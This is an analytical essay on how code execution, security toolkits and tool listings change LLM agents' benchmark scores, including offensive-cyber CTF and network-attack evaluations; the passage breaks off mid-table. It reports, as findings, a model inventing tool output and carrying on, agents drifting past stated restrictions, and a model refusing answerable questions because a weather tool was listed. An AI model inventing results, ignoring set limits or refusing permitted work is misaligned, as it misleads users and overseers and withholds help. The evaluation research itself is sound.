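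These carrying mistakes were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so adding two 300-digit numbers involves about 57 of them. With p = 1%, the model would avoid carrying mistakes in about 56% of such sums. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly.

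Those models are now old. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, notes that commercial models have improved at arithmetic, though they still make mistakes and often use tools for larger calculations. Longer reasoning also helps, but according to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models could use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. At 100 tokens per second, 30,000 tokens would take 300 seconds, which is all the time Iordache allowed.

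The Delft results don't show whether the agents gained from running programs or just from writing their reasoning as code, which might make it more orderly. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, which tested six models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, on 40 kinds of algorithmic task. Models that reasoned in ordinary language got 17.2% of answers right. When they wrote a program and then worked out its output themselves, they got 17.4% right. When Python ran the same programs, 48.8% of the answers were right.

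Almost all of the benefit therefore came from execution. In 33.1% of cases, running the program gave the right answer when the model's own simulation failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.6%. Each model had one chance to write its program. An agent can read an error message and try again, so code execution may help agents even more.

The advantage of running code also grows with the length of the calculation. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trained copies of a small open model to answer arithmetic questions either in text or by writing Python. As the number of operations rose from two to six, accuracy in text fell from 69% to 11%, while accuracy with executed Python never dropped below 86%.

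### Where Python made no difference

The Delft agents did not need Python for Greek Cipher, one of the classic ciphers. Claude 4.5 Haiku solved it in all three attempts by reasoning alone. Such ciphers typically replace letters with other symbols, so a model can often work out the message from familiar language patterns without exact calculation.

On a poster about the project, Iordache writes that "pure reasoning works better" on pattern-based tasks. The evidence is five successes in 18 attempts without Python and four with it. Python gave no obvious benefit, but a difference of one success is too small to show that it did any harm.

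The agents solved none of the three stream-cipher and hash tasks. A stream cipher combines a message with a long sequence of apparently random digits, and a hash function turns data into a short fingerprint. Iordache concludes that the models lacked the ability to solve these tasks, whatever tools they had. That may be true of these models under these limits, but with zero successes in 27 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

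The time limit could also have affected the results. With the standard library, 75 of the 77 failed attempts across all the tasks ran out of time. Wang and colleagues allowed their agents 100 steps, four times as many as Iordache did. With more time, agents might have had some successes on the stream-cipher and hash tasks. Without any, the test can't show whether Python helps with those tasks.

### Do extra tools hurt weaker models?

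Iordache proposes that models need a minimum level of reasoning ability to benefit from a large set of tools. Below this level, choosing and installing packages takes up effort that the model needs for the task. Iordache bases this on how each model's results changed between the standard library and the open environment.

| Model | Standard library | Open environment | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
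|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 18 of 45 | 11 of 45 | −15.6 (−35 to +3) |
| Grok 4.1, fast version | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 0 (−20 to +20) |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 22 of 45 | 24 of 45 | +4.4 (−16 to +25) |

These intervals use the standard formula for the difference between two proportions. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the calculation is:

```
standard error = √(0.400 × 0.600 / 45 + 0.244 × 0.756 / 45) = 0.097
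95% interval   = −0.156 ± 1.96 × 0.097
```

All three intervals include zero. Grok 4.1 Reasoning's gain of two attempts could easily be chance. Haiku's loss of seven is more suggestive, but the threshold claim also depends on the two models responding differently. The gap between their changes is 20 points, with an interval from about −8 to +48, so the data do not establish a difference.

The formula treats the attempts as independent, although each model attempted the same 15 tasks three times. Comparing results task by task would be better, but the result would depend on how Haiku's lost successes were spread across the tasks. If the whole loss came from three tasks and nothing else changed, the probability of all three moving in the same direction by chance would be one in four. If Haiku lost one success on each of seven tasks, the probability would be one in 64.

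The threshold also doesn't explain why Haiku did worse in the open environment and the fast version of Grok did not, since both had the same score with the standard library. If that difference is real, a narrower skill, such as installing software reliably, might explain it better than general success on these tasks. With only three models from two companies, it is also hard to tell a threshold apart from other differences between the models.

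The delays from installation are more believable than the threshold. On the tasks solved at both levels, successful runs took an average of 82.7 seconds in the open environment and 68.8 seconds with the standard library. Iordache also found failed installations and badly formed commands in the logs. Under a five-minute limit, such delays can make a run fail even if the model reasons just as well.

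Lost time doesn't fully explain Haiku's decline, however. Its timeouts fell from 27 to 20 in the open environment, while two attempts crashed and 12 failed in some other way. These 12 may have reached the step limit or ended early, but the published totals don't separate the two cases. A fourth level with useful packages already installed would have shown whether Haiku had trouble using the extra software or only installing it. For work that needs specialised tools, Iordache recommends avoiding small models and setting up the environment in advance. Advance set-up seems sensible even if there is no threshold, because it saves the agent installation time.

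### How much of the gain could come from the instructions?

The experiment changed the agents' instructions as well as their tools. Each level of access had its own system prompt, the instructions that come before the task. Iordache noticed that models tended to ignore restrictions after five to ten steps, so the reasoning-only agent also received a reminder at every step that it could only reason.

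Iordache nevertheless attributes the differences in performance to the tools themselves, which is probably close to the truth for the RSA tasks. The reasoning-only agents failed all 63 attempts, and better wording is unlikely to help a model carry out millions of exact steps as text in five minutes. The instructions could matter more on the classic ciphers, where a repeated reminder might distract a model that could otherwise solve the task. They could also explain some of the small difference between the standard library and the open environment.

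*E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday product tasks, tested the same models with and without a code-execution tool, then separated the tasks by whether each model used code when it could. For the three models in the supplementary analysis with enough tasks of each kind, removing the tool barely changed performance or cost on the tasks where they hadn't used code. This is the expected result if the benefit came from running code and not from seeing the tool in the prompt.

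On tasks where models always used code, removing it forced them to make many separate calls to other tools, and their scores often fell. Those calls could sometimes replace a program, but the reasoning-only agents in Delft had no such substitute.

### Paired scores for newer models

Laboratory reports also cover much stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes results with and without tools on three benchmarks that involve images or documents. In all three tests, the tools were a container for running code and a tool for cropping images. The models used their highest reasoning effort on Chartography and BenchCAD. The scores below are averages over five runs.

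| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography: reading specialised charts | 17.0% → 75.0% | 29.6% → 83.0% | 36.0% → 85.2% |
| BenchCAD: writing code for 3D parts | 0.277 → 0.521 | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.378 → 0.678 |
| GDP.pdf: answering questions about documents | 77.5% → 84.8% | 83.4% → 85.5% | 81.8% → 87.3% |

BenchCAD scores measure how closely the model's shape overlaps with the correct one, with 1 being a perfect match. With tools, a model can run its code, look at the resulting shape and correct it. On Chartography, it can enlarge part of a chart and measure it. Code execution therefore helps with checking and measurement as well as arithmetic, but the models also had a cropping tool, so we can't tell how much of each gain comes from code.

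These results also weaken the claim that stronger models always gain more from tools. On Chartography, Opus 4.8 had the lowest score without tools and gained the most from them. On BenchCAD it gained the least, while Opus 5 overtook Mythos 5. This is not a direct test of the claim, because Anthropic compared no tools with some tools, while Iordache's threshold concerns adding more tools to Python. But the results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

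Other paired scores are weaker evidence about the effect of code execution. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. In the July tests of the same benchmark, the tools included web search as well as code execution, so a gain in those tests could come from finding information online.

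Tools made almost no difference to Opus 5's score on research mathematics. Anthropic tested the model with and without tools on 49 problems from ArXivMath, which takes its questions from recent papers, and ran each problem four times in each condition. The model answered correctly in 178 of 196 attempts without tools (90.8%) and 179 with them (91.3%). Opus 5 also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. Those problems require proofs, so a model can make progress through general arguments instead of calculating with very large numbers.

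## Do specialised security tools add anything to a shell and Python?

An agent with a shell can run any program on its machine, so an evaluator can give it new software without changing its list of callable tools. Security testers often work on Kali Linux, a version of Linux with programs for finding and testing weaknesses. Kali gives access to more than 2,000 packages of security tools, according to *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn plain requests into Kali commands.

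The best public evidence that specialised security tools help comes from *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, in which Tyler Merves and colleagues compared ten models on NYU CTF Bench. Agents solved 19 more of the 200 tasks, a gain of 9.5 percentage points, on a Kali machine with over 100 security tools than on Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux. The comparison of Kali and Ubuntu reportedly used Gemini 3 Pro, whose score rose from 42.5% to 52%.

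### What changed between Ubuntu and Kali

Chance alone could produce some of this gain. How much depends on the number of tasks that moved in each direction. A simple test divides the net gain by the square root of the number of tasks whose result changed:

```
24 gained, 5 lost:    (24 − 5) / √29  = 3.5
59 gained, 40 lost:   (59 − 40) / √99 = 1.9
```

Values above about 2 are unlikely to come from chance, so the gain is convincing unless the agent failed nearly 40 tasks on Kali that it had solved on Ubuntu, which would be a lot for one model.

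The Ubuntu machine may already have had some security software. The container that Shao and colleagues supplied with the benchmark runs Ubuntu and includes a reverse-engineering program, advanced mathematics software, an emulator for other processors and a Python package for CTF work. If Merves and colleagues started from something similar, they compared a modest set of tools with a large one, and starting with none would probably have produced a bigger gain.

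The Kali set-up also included documentation and agents that look for suitable tools during a task. These additions may help when an agent would otherwise fail because it never tries the right program, even though it is installed. So we can't credit all 9.5 points to the installed software. A cleaner design would include a Kali machine without these additions and an Ubuntu machine with equivalent help for its own programs.

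Models can learn to choose the right program and call it correctly. *KaliBench* reports that training a small, 8-billion-parameter model on its tasks raised the model's average score by 7.5 percentage points. It also notes that describing hundreds of tools in a prompt is usually impractical because the descriptions take up too much space. An agent on Kali therefore depends heavily on what it remembers about the software from training, or on some way of looking it up.

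Memorised solutions may also have hidden part of Kali's benefit. Lee and colleagues ran older agents on NYU CTF Bench and on five live competitions with new tasks. The agents solved 14.4% of the benchmark tasks but only 6.3% of the live ones. The researchers suspect that the models had seen some of the benchmark's solutions in training.

### Extra advice often lowered the score

Merves and colleagues also tested two kinds of additional prompting. With automatic prompting, a separate agent explores the task and writes the opening prompt for the other agents. Category tips are advice in the prompt for the type of task, such as cryptography or web security. In well-equipped environments, both often lowered performance.

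One plausible reason is that a strong model already knows the general advice, so the tips mostly push it towards a standard approach when the task needs something else. The opening prompt might also lead the agent to misread the task early and stick with that reading. The measured benefit of Kali could therefore depend on the prompt, so a fair comparison should use the prompt that works best on each machine.

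Adding even one or two sentences to a prompt can change an agent's score. Lee and colleagues told an agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment", and the share of tasks it solved within three attempts fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They took the drop as a sign that the agent had been relying on memorised solutions. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model could also interpret the instruction as a ban on using general security knowledge, which would make it worse at solving tasks without memorised solutions too.

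### Terminals, debuggers and web search

Experiments that isolate a single security tool are fairly rare. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, found ablation studies in only about 26% of the papers it covered. The earlier experiments used much weaker models, but they recorded how the agents used each tool, which helps explain why some tools made the agents perform worse.

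Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds on Cybench in 2024. The first, the standard scaffold, let the model write its reflections and plans before each bash command. The second let it write only the command. The third kept a terminal session open between commands so the agent could use interactive programs. The fourth added web search to the standard scaffold.

All four agents ran on Kali, so the experiment doesn't test whether Kali's software helps. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each agent solved in the best of three attempts. In the guided runs, the agent answered a series of questions that led it through the task.

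| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash with written plans | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Bash, commands only | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Persistent terminal | 8 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Web search | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model, because Claude did better with the persistent terminal and web search while GPT-4o did worse. But most of the differences are only one or two tasks, and even Claude's rise from 7 to 11 tasks could be luck. If it gained four tasks and lost none, all four would move in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

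The transcripts make the difference between the models more believable. In the persistent terminal, a command runs only if the agent ends it with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. In one run GPT-4o left this out, saw no output, decided that the terminal was broken, and took eight more steps, out of a limit of 15, to send a command properly. Claude formatted its commands correctly throughout, and in one task it stopped a slow program with a keyboard interrupt and ran a narrower version.

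Web search sometimes helped only because it gave Claude the idea of using a tool it already had. On one task, Claude had to exchange several messages with a server. Without search, it usually chose a command-line program that made this awkward. With search, it looked up how to communicate with a server and then wrote a short script in Python, which had been available all along. A current model would hardly need to look that up.

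The surrounding software still affects some current models much more than others. *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the security company Wiz, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% in a simple agent built with Google's ADK toolkit and 59.3% in Claude Code. Gemini 4 Argon scored about 77% in both scaffolds that Wiz lists for it. Scaffolds differ in their prompts and memory as well as their tools, so Sonnet 5's gain of 17 points can't be attributed to any one of these. But the gain is larger than the one from Kali, and it required no extra security programs.

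An ordinary bash tool runs one command and then returns, so it handles interactive programs badly because they wait for further input. *EnIGMA*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, gave an agent two tools for such programs: a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the user can inspect it, and a tool for exchanging messages with a server. The paper reports that the new tools and interfaces substantially improved the agent's performance on 390 tasks from four benchmarks.

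In the same experiments, the model sometimes made up a result and carried on as though a program had produced it, without interacting with the environment at all. The developers call this soliloquizing. Better tools can't fix this failure, because a model gets no benefit from a debugger if it invents the debugger's output.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more recent benchmark, DeepRed, in which agents on a Kali machine try to break into ten deliberately vulnerable machines. Every agent had web search, so measuring what search adds would need a second set of runs without it. As a safeguard, the search tool filters out known solutions, and in the runs that the team checked by hand, nothing directly related to the challenges had got through.

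The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed an average of 35% of the milestones towards a solution. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that most models could operate Kali's programs. The agents failed because they repeated commands that didn't work, started over, or did not put together what they had learned. They could take up to 60 steps, but made most of their progress in the first 20. More security software would do little for agents that fail in these ways. However, the team set a price limit when choosing models, and today's strongest agents would probably get much further.

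### When a custom toolkit made the difference

The largest effect of a specialised tool comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each. With ordinary access, no model completed a full attack on any network, and only one extracted any files. With a toolkit called Incalmo, the models between them fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four.

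Incalmo works at a higher level than a debugger or a scanner. The model chooses the next action, and the toolkit converts it into specific commands. The result suggests that those models could often choose a sensible next step but could not reliably carry it out across many machines. The toolkit would help less elsewhere than this gain implies, because the researchers built parts of it with these scenarios in mind and the networks had no active defences.

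Newer models can do some of this work without the specialised toolkit. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Anthropic post about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded on a minority of the networks with only a bash shell on a standard Kali machine. On one of them, a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, it succeeded in two of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, but the earlier models had never completed a full attack without the toolkit.

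So a toolkit that one generation of models needed became optional for a later one, at least on some networks. Incalmo may still be useful, because Sonnet 4.5 might succeed more often or on more networks with it. The model still had Kali's standard programs, so we can infer very little from this result about how it would perform on a bare machine.

### Why the effects differ so much in size

Unlike Incalmo, the security software tested in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* seemed barely to matter. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) built a simple agent for InterCode CTF that used GPT-4o for most steps and o1-preview for planning. They moved it to Kali and installed the programs and Python packages that the model had tried to use in earlier runs. The agent solved 81 of 85 tasks within five attempts, and 78 without the additional packages.

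Three tasks out of 85 sounds trivial beside the 19 that Kali added on NYU CTF Bench, but the two results started from very different places. An agent that already solves 95% of its tasks has at most five points to gain from any tool. The logit scale, which the institutes' analysis used, allows a fairer comparison:

```
NYU CTF Bench:   ln(0.52 / 0.48) − ln(0.425 / 0.575) = 0.38
InterCode CTF:   ln(81 / 4) − ln(78 / 7)             = 0.60
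```

On this scale, the packages mattered at least as much to the plain agent as Kali did to Gemini 3 Pro. With a shift of 0.38, the plain agent would have lost fewer than two tasks. But I would not rely on the 0.60, because it depends on whether the agent failed four tasks or seven.

Most of the other changes that Turtayev and colleagues tried also had effects so small that they may be partly noise. They altered seven parts of the agent, one at a time. Five of the changes, including a shorter time limit for commands and the removal of the planning step, each reduced the number of tasks solved by two to four. Only two changes did clearly more damage. The agent solved ten fewer tasks with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and eight fewer without a feature that kept the model's output in the right format.

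Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds also shrinks the measured loss. A fall in the single-attempt success rate from 80% to 50% would lower the measured score by only about three points, roughly the drop that Turtayev and colleagues measured.

An agent with a shell and an internet connection may be able to install the software it lacks, which makes preinstalled software partly redundant. The plain agent had internet access and up to 30 turns, so it could probably have installed some of the missing packages in a few turns. If the Ubuntu agents in the 2026 study could do the same, the 9.5 points partly measure the convenience of having the software ready. Preventing agents from installing software would give a better estimate of how much the software itself helps.

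How much specialised tools add also depends on the mix of tasks. A debugger is most useful for exploiting program flaws and reverse engineering, but doesn't help with most ciphers. The table lists the main kinds of specialised software alongside the number of tasks in each category.

| Category | Software that tends to help | Cybench (40 tasks) | InterCode, as used for the plain agent (85 tasks) |
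|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Mathematics packages | 16 | 15 |
| Reverse engineering | Programs that make machine code readable | 6 | 26 |
| Web security | Programs that examine websites | 8 | 2 |
| Forensics | Programs that recover files and inspect network traffic | 4 | 12 |
| Exploitation | Debuggers | 2 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous or general skills | Varies | 4 | 29 |

If a debugger raised success on exploitation tasks from 25% to 50%, the overall score would rise by only 1.25 points on Cybench and 0.3 points on the InterCode set. A debugger can therefore look useless in an overall score even when it doubles success on the tasks that call for one. Similarly, most of the benefit of installable packages in the Delft experiment came from a single RSA task.

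Turtayev and colleagues compare their plain agent with the one in *EnIGMA*, which solved 72 of 100 InterCode tasks. The plain agent did better even though they had banned interactive programs, and it would still lead by 81 to 72 if all 15 tasks they excluded counted as failures. They conclude that interactive tools are not necessary for strong performance. That holds for these beginners' tasks, only one of which involves exploitation, but the result is weak evidence about harder ones. The plain agent also had five attempts at each task and help from o1-preview, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of the tools.

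Agents now also reach the ceiling on tasks well beyond the beginners' ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of challenges on which people with AI assistance had struggled. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, later solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Another security program can't raise a perfect score, but it might still save time or money, so evaluators who want to measure its value should compare cost and steps per solved task.

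Harder tests would leave more room for success rates to differ. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several companies are redesigning their cybersecurity benchmarks, and Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real systems with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants weaknesses or tells the model where to look. These tasks are closer to the work that security tools were built for, so removing the tools there would be a more demanding test than any of the CTF experiments.

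## Can a tool change the result merely by being listed?

Merely listing a tool can change the result, at least on short questions. A language model's only information about its tools is in the text it receives. Removing a tool therefore usually changes the prompt too, and the new prompt can alter the score even if the agent would never have used the tool.

According to *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), a tool definition has four parts: a name, a description, a schema that sets out the inputs, and the output. A simple one might look like this:

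```
name:         python
description:  Runs a Python script and returns what it prints.
input:        code (text, required)
output:       text
```

A basic scaffold resends every tool definition on each turn. The paper's rule of thumb is 200 to 500 tokens per tool, so five tools over 50 turns would use at most 125,000 tokens, or 5% of the limit in the institutes' joint test. With 120 tools and 30 turns, the total is about 1.4 million. For an agent with few tools, the wording of the list probably matters more than its length.

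When a developer disables a tool in *ToolRegistry* (2025), a library for managing tools, the library automatically removes it from the definitions that the model receives.

Even a tool that doesn't work can affect a score. Its description may change how the model approaches the task, and the format of its calls may interrupt the model's reasoning or force it to write in an unfamiliar way. A working tool can also affect the score through the results it returns.

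### Questions that needed no tool

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of questions for *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026). The questions covered ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. One question in each pair needed the tool, such as a request for the current weather in Paris. The other was on the same subject but outside the tool's function, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the questions that needed no tool, first with no tool listed and then with the related tool available, which they could call or ignore.

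| Model | Correct, no tool listed | Correct, tool listed | Called the tool | Correct, tool listed and instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
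| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Average | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% | 88.0% |

Needless calls can't explain most of Flash-Lite's decline. With the tool listed, it got 383 of the 500 questions wrong but called the tool in only 39 trials, so at least 344 of those failures happened without a call. Llama called its tool so often that calls could account for all of its failures. Grok made 80 needless calls and still answered every question correctly, so such calls don't always cause wrong answers.

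In one example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool listed, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues think some models treat the tool's function as a limit on what they may answer.

The effect of the added instruction supports this explanation. The instruction told the models that tools were optional and did not limit their general knowledge, and that they should answer directly if the tool didn't suit the question. It raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. The questions and tools stayed the same, so the models must have known many of the answers they had failed to give.

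On the questions that did need a tool, the instruction lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 84.6% to 79.8% and raised Llama's from 35.0% to 87.2%. GPT-OSS used the tool in 72.4% of trials, down from 94.4% without the instruction.

Each model answered each question only once per condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models tested, judged all the answers, including its own. Neither limitation is likely to explain a fall of 76 points. A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to agents, because the test used short questions with a single correct answer and tools with narrow purposes. A model may be less likely to treat bash as a limit on what it may do, because bash can do almost anything.

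In another condition, slightly closer to an agent's work, the model first used the tool successfully on the paired question and then answered the question that needed no tool. Llama's score recovered from 38.0% to 65.2% and Flash-Lite's from 23.4% to 39.0%, but the other two Gemini models did slightly worse than before. So the problem can persist even after a model has used the tool properly.

Differences in training might explain why Grok and GPT-OSS were almost unaffected. *ASTRA* (2026), a method for training agents, gave better results when the training tasks included irrelevant tools, because the model had to learn to reject them. It is unknown whether Grok and GPT-OSS were trained this way.

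### The order and length of the list

The arrangement of the tool descriptions may also matter. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and gave them 158 additional tools for jobs such as copying a spreadsheet column. The prompt normally described only the tools relevant to the current application, in alphabetical order.

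When Jia and colleagues shuffled the order of the tool descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 20.5% to 22.7%. The whole gain came from the 111 tasks that no tool made more efficient, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 18.0%. In nearly all the successes on those tasks after the shuffle, the agent called no tool. If the effect is real, the order of the list changed how the agent used the mouse and keyboard.

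The gain may be due to chance. It amounts to about nine tasks, and if each figure came from a single run, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −1 to +17 percentage points. Jia and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs because the scores fluctuated.

Describing all 158 tools at once lowered the overall success rate to 15.5%. On the 250 tasks where a tool could help, the share that the agent solved with a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%, probably because it had trouble finding the right tool in such a long list. The overall rate was still about twice the 7.4% that the agent scored with no additional tools. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that adding tools can help or hurt this kind of agent, depending on how the underlying model decides when to use them.

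### Separating the format, the call and the result

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure each part of a tool's effect by adding one part at a time. Their main test used a calculator and 500 school mathematics problems, each in five versions, four of which had distracting or redundant sentences added. The table shows the share of correct answers at each step.

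| What the model had | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| A tool-style prompt but no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| A calculator that returned nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| A working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The differences between successive rows give the cost of the format, the cost of the calling protocol and the gain from execution. For GPT-4.1-mini, they are:

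```
format:      86.76 − 90.72 =  −3.96
protocol:    48.84 − 86.76 = −37.92
execution:   76.60 − 48.84 = +27.76
                             ------
total:                       −14.12
```

Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling protocol a "tool-use tax". In this test, all three models did worse with a calculator than without one because this loss was larger than the gain from execution.

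The estimated loss from the calling protocol is probably much too high. The prompt told the models to do arithmetic only with the calculator, so a model that followed this instruction could not solve the problem when the calculator returned nothing useful. The 38-point loss therefore combines the burden of making calls with the effect of relying on a broken tool, which also inflates the estimated gain from execution.

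Comparing the working calculator with the tool-style prompt avoids this problem. In that comparison, the calculator lowered accuracy by 10.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.8 for Qwen3-32B and 32.8 for Qwen3-4B. One reason is that the models often stopped too early. They averaged 1.0 to 1.5 calls per problem, and in at least half of each model's failures they had not completed enough calculations to reach the answer.

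The instructions may also explain some of the total loss. The plain-reasoning prompt told models to think step by step before answering, while the calculator prompt asked only for a brief explanation at the end. The distracting sentences are a less likely cause, although the paper presents the loss as a problem that arises with them. The gap between plain reasoning and the working calculator was even larger on the original problems, which lacked those sentences, at 17.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

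These problems also gave the calculator little chance to help. In 90% to 95% of the cases where a working calculator turned a wrong answer into a right one, the same model had also solved the problem by plain reasoning. In the Delft experiment, by contrast, the models solved none of the RSA tasks without running code, so losing a few points to the calling format would hardly matter there.

Another way to separate a call from its result is to edit the record of an agent's actions and have the agent answer again. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, did this with two agents that write code to examine images. They either kept the call and blanked out the result, or kept the result and deleted the call.

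On DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics questions, the agent DeepEyesV2 normally scored 57.6%. It scored 57.5% with the results blanked out and 48.4% with the calls deleted but the results left in. Writing the code seems to have helped more than running it, perhaps because it made the agent set out its reasoning. But some of the drop may have come from the agent being confused by results without calls. The other agent, Thyme, seemed to depend slightly more on the results, but it used its tool too rarely for the difference to mean much. On charts, for example, it called the tool for only 16 questions.

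A tool's results matter far more when the model cannot do the work itself. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models used code execution to complete part of a long reasoning problem. The researchers then disabled execution but left the earlier work in the prompt. The models got the next step right in at most 0.4% of trials, about the same as guessing.

The required format can also stop an agent from using tools that work. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a business workflow in which the model had to give its output in a fixed structure. The model made no tool calls and completed none of the tasks. When the developers split the work into two passes, with the tool calls in the first, the model made five to eight calls and completed every task. An evaluator who saw only the single-pass scores might conclude that the tools were useless.

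### Removing every tool from two scaffolds

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed all the tools from two open-source scaffolds, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. It deleted the tool descriptions and related instructions but kept the model, the budget and the rest of the agent loop the same. It tested two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6, on 198 difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond and the 30 problems of AIME 26, a mathematics competition.

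Removing the tool list lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and test with ZeroClaw, but raised it in three of the four with OpenCode. The length of the list doesn't explain the difference. Both scaffolds offered a shell, file tools and web access, but ZeroClaw also listed tools for weather, scheduling and drawing, which would be of little use in a mathematics competition. If clutter were the main problem, removing the list should have helped ZeroClaw more than OpenCode.

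The paper gives more detail on Kimi with OpenCode, which made four attempts at each AIME problem:

| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 104 of 120 (86.7%) | 116 of 120 (96.7%) |
| Problems solved at least once | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Problems solved on all four attempts | not reported | 29 of 30 |

Removing the tools made the agent more consistent, but the agent no longer solved one problem that it had solved at least once with them. This is weak evidence that the problem requires a tool, because the failures could be chance. If the agent without tools had a one-in-four chance of solving the problem on each attempt, it would still fail all four attempts about 32% of the time.

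The gain of 12 successful attempts is stronger evidence, but it is less certain than the total of 120 attempts suggests. The agent improved on at least five problems and got worse on one. If it improved on only five, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if it improved on ten or more.

Zhou and colleagues say that their comparison changed both the prompt and the available tools. Kimi may have done better because it no longer spent time on unhelpful calls, or because the shorter prompt let it reason as it usually does. The natural way to run an agent without tools is to delete the tool descriptions and tell the agent nothing else, but the resulting score can't distinguish between these explanations.

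### Two ways to remove one tool

When evaluators disable a tool, they can leave its description in the prompt or delete it. If they leave it, the model may keep calling the tool, as the agents occasionally did in the joint test. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism with OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. A server withdrew a small arithmetic tool during a session, but a call made from the saved definition still reached the server and failed there.

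Deleting the description avoids these failed calls, but the model now works from a different prompt. As a result, each comparison measures something different:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Working tool against disabled tool, described in both cases | The value of a working tool to an agent that expects one, including the cost of failed calls |
| Working tool with its description against neither | The combined effect of the description, the call format and the results |
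| Disabled tool with its description against neither | The harm from describing a tool that doesn't work |
| Irrelevant tool with its description against neither | The effect of the description, plus any needless calls |

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In the calculator experiment, GPT-4.1-mini scored 76.6% with a working calculator. It scored 48.8% when the calculator was still listed but returned nothing useful, so against that baseline the working calculator raised the score by about 28 points. With the tool-style prompt and no calculator, the model scored 86.8%, so against that baseline the working calculator lowered the score by about 10 points.

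A disabled tool would probably do less harm to an agent with bash or Python than the useless calculator did to GPT-4.1-mini. That model called the calculator only 1.2 times per problem, and its instructions told it not to do the arithmetic any other way. An agent that receives a clear error message can switch to another tool, as the agents in the joint test often did.

The joint test made the first comparison in the table. The Delft experiment was closer to the second, although the reminders to its reasoning-only agent added another difference. The two experiments would therefore have measured different things even if they had used the same models and tasks.

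## How do researchers divide the credit between tools, prompts and models?

Most of the experiments so far removed one thing at a time from a working agent. This takes few runs and is easy to understand, but it is misleading when two parts can do the same job, as bash and Python often can. The scores below are invented to show the problem.

| Tools the agent has | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
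| Neither | 5% |
| Bash only | 57% |
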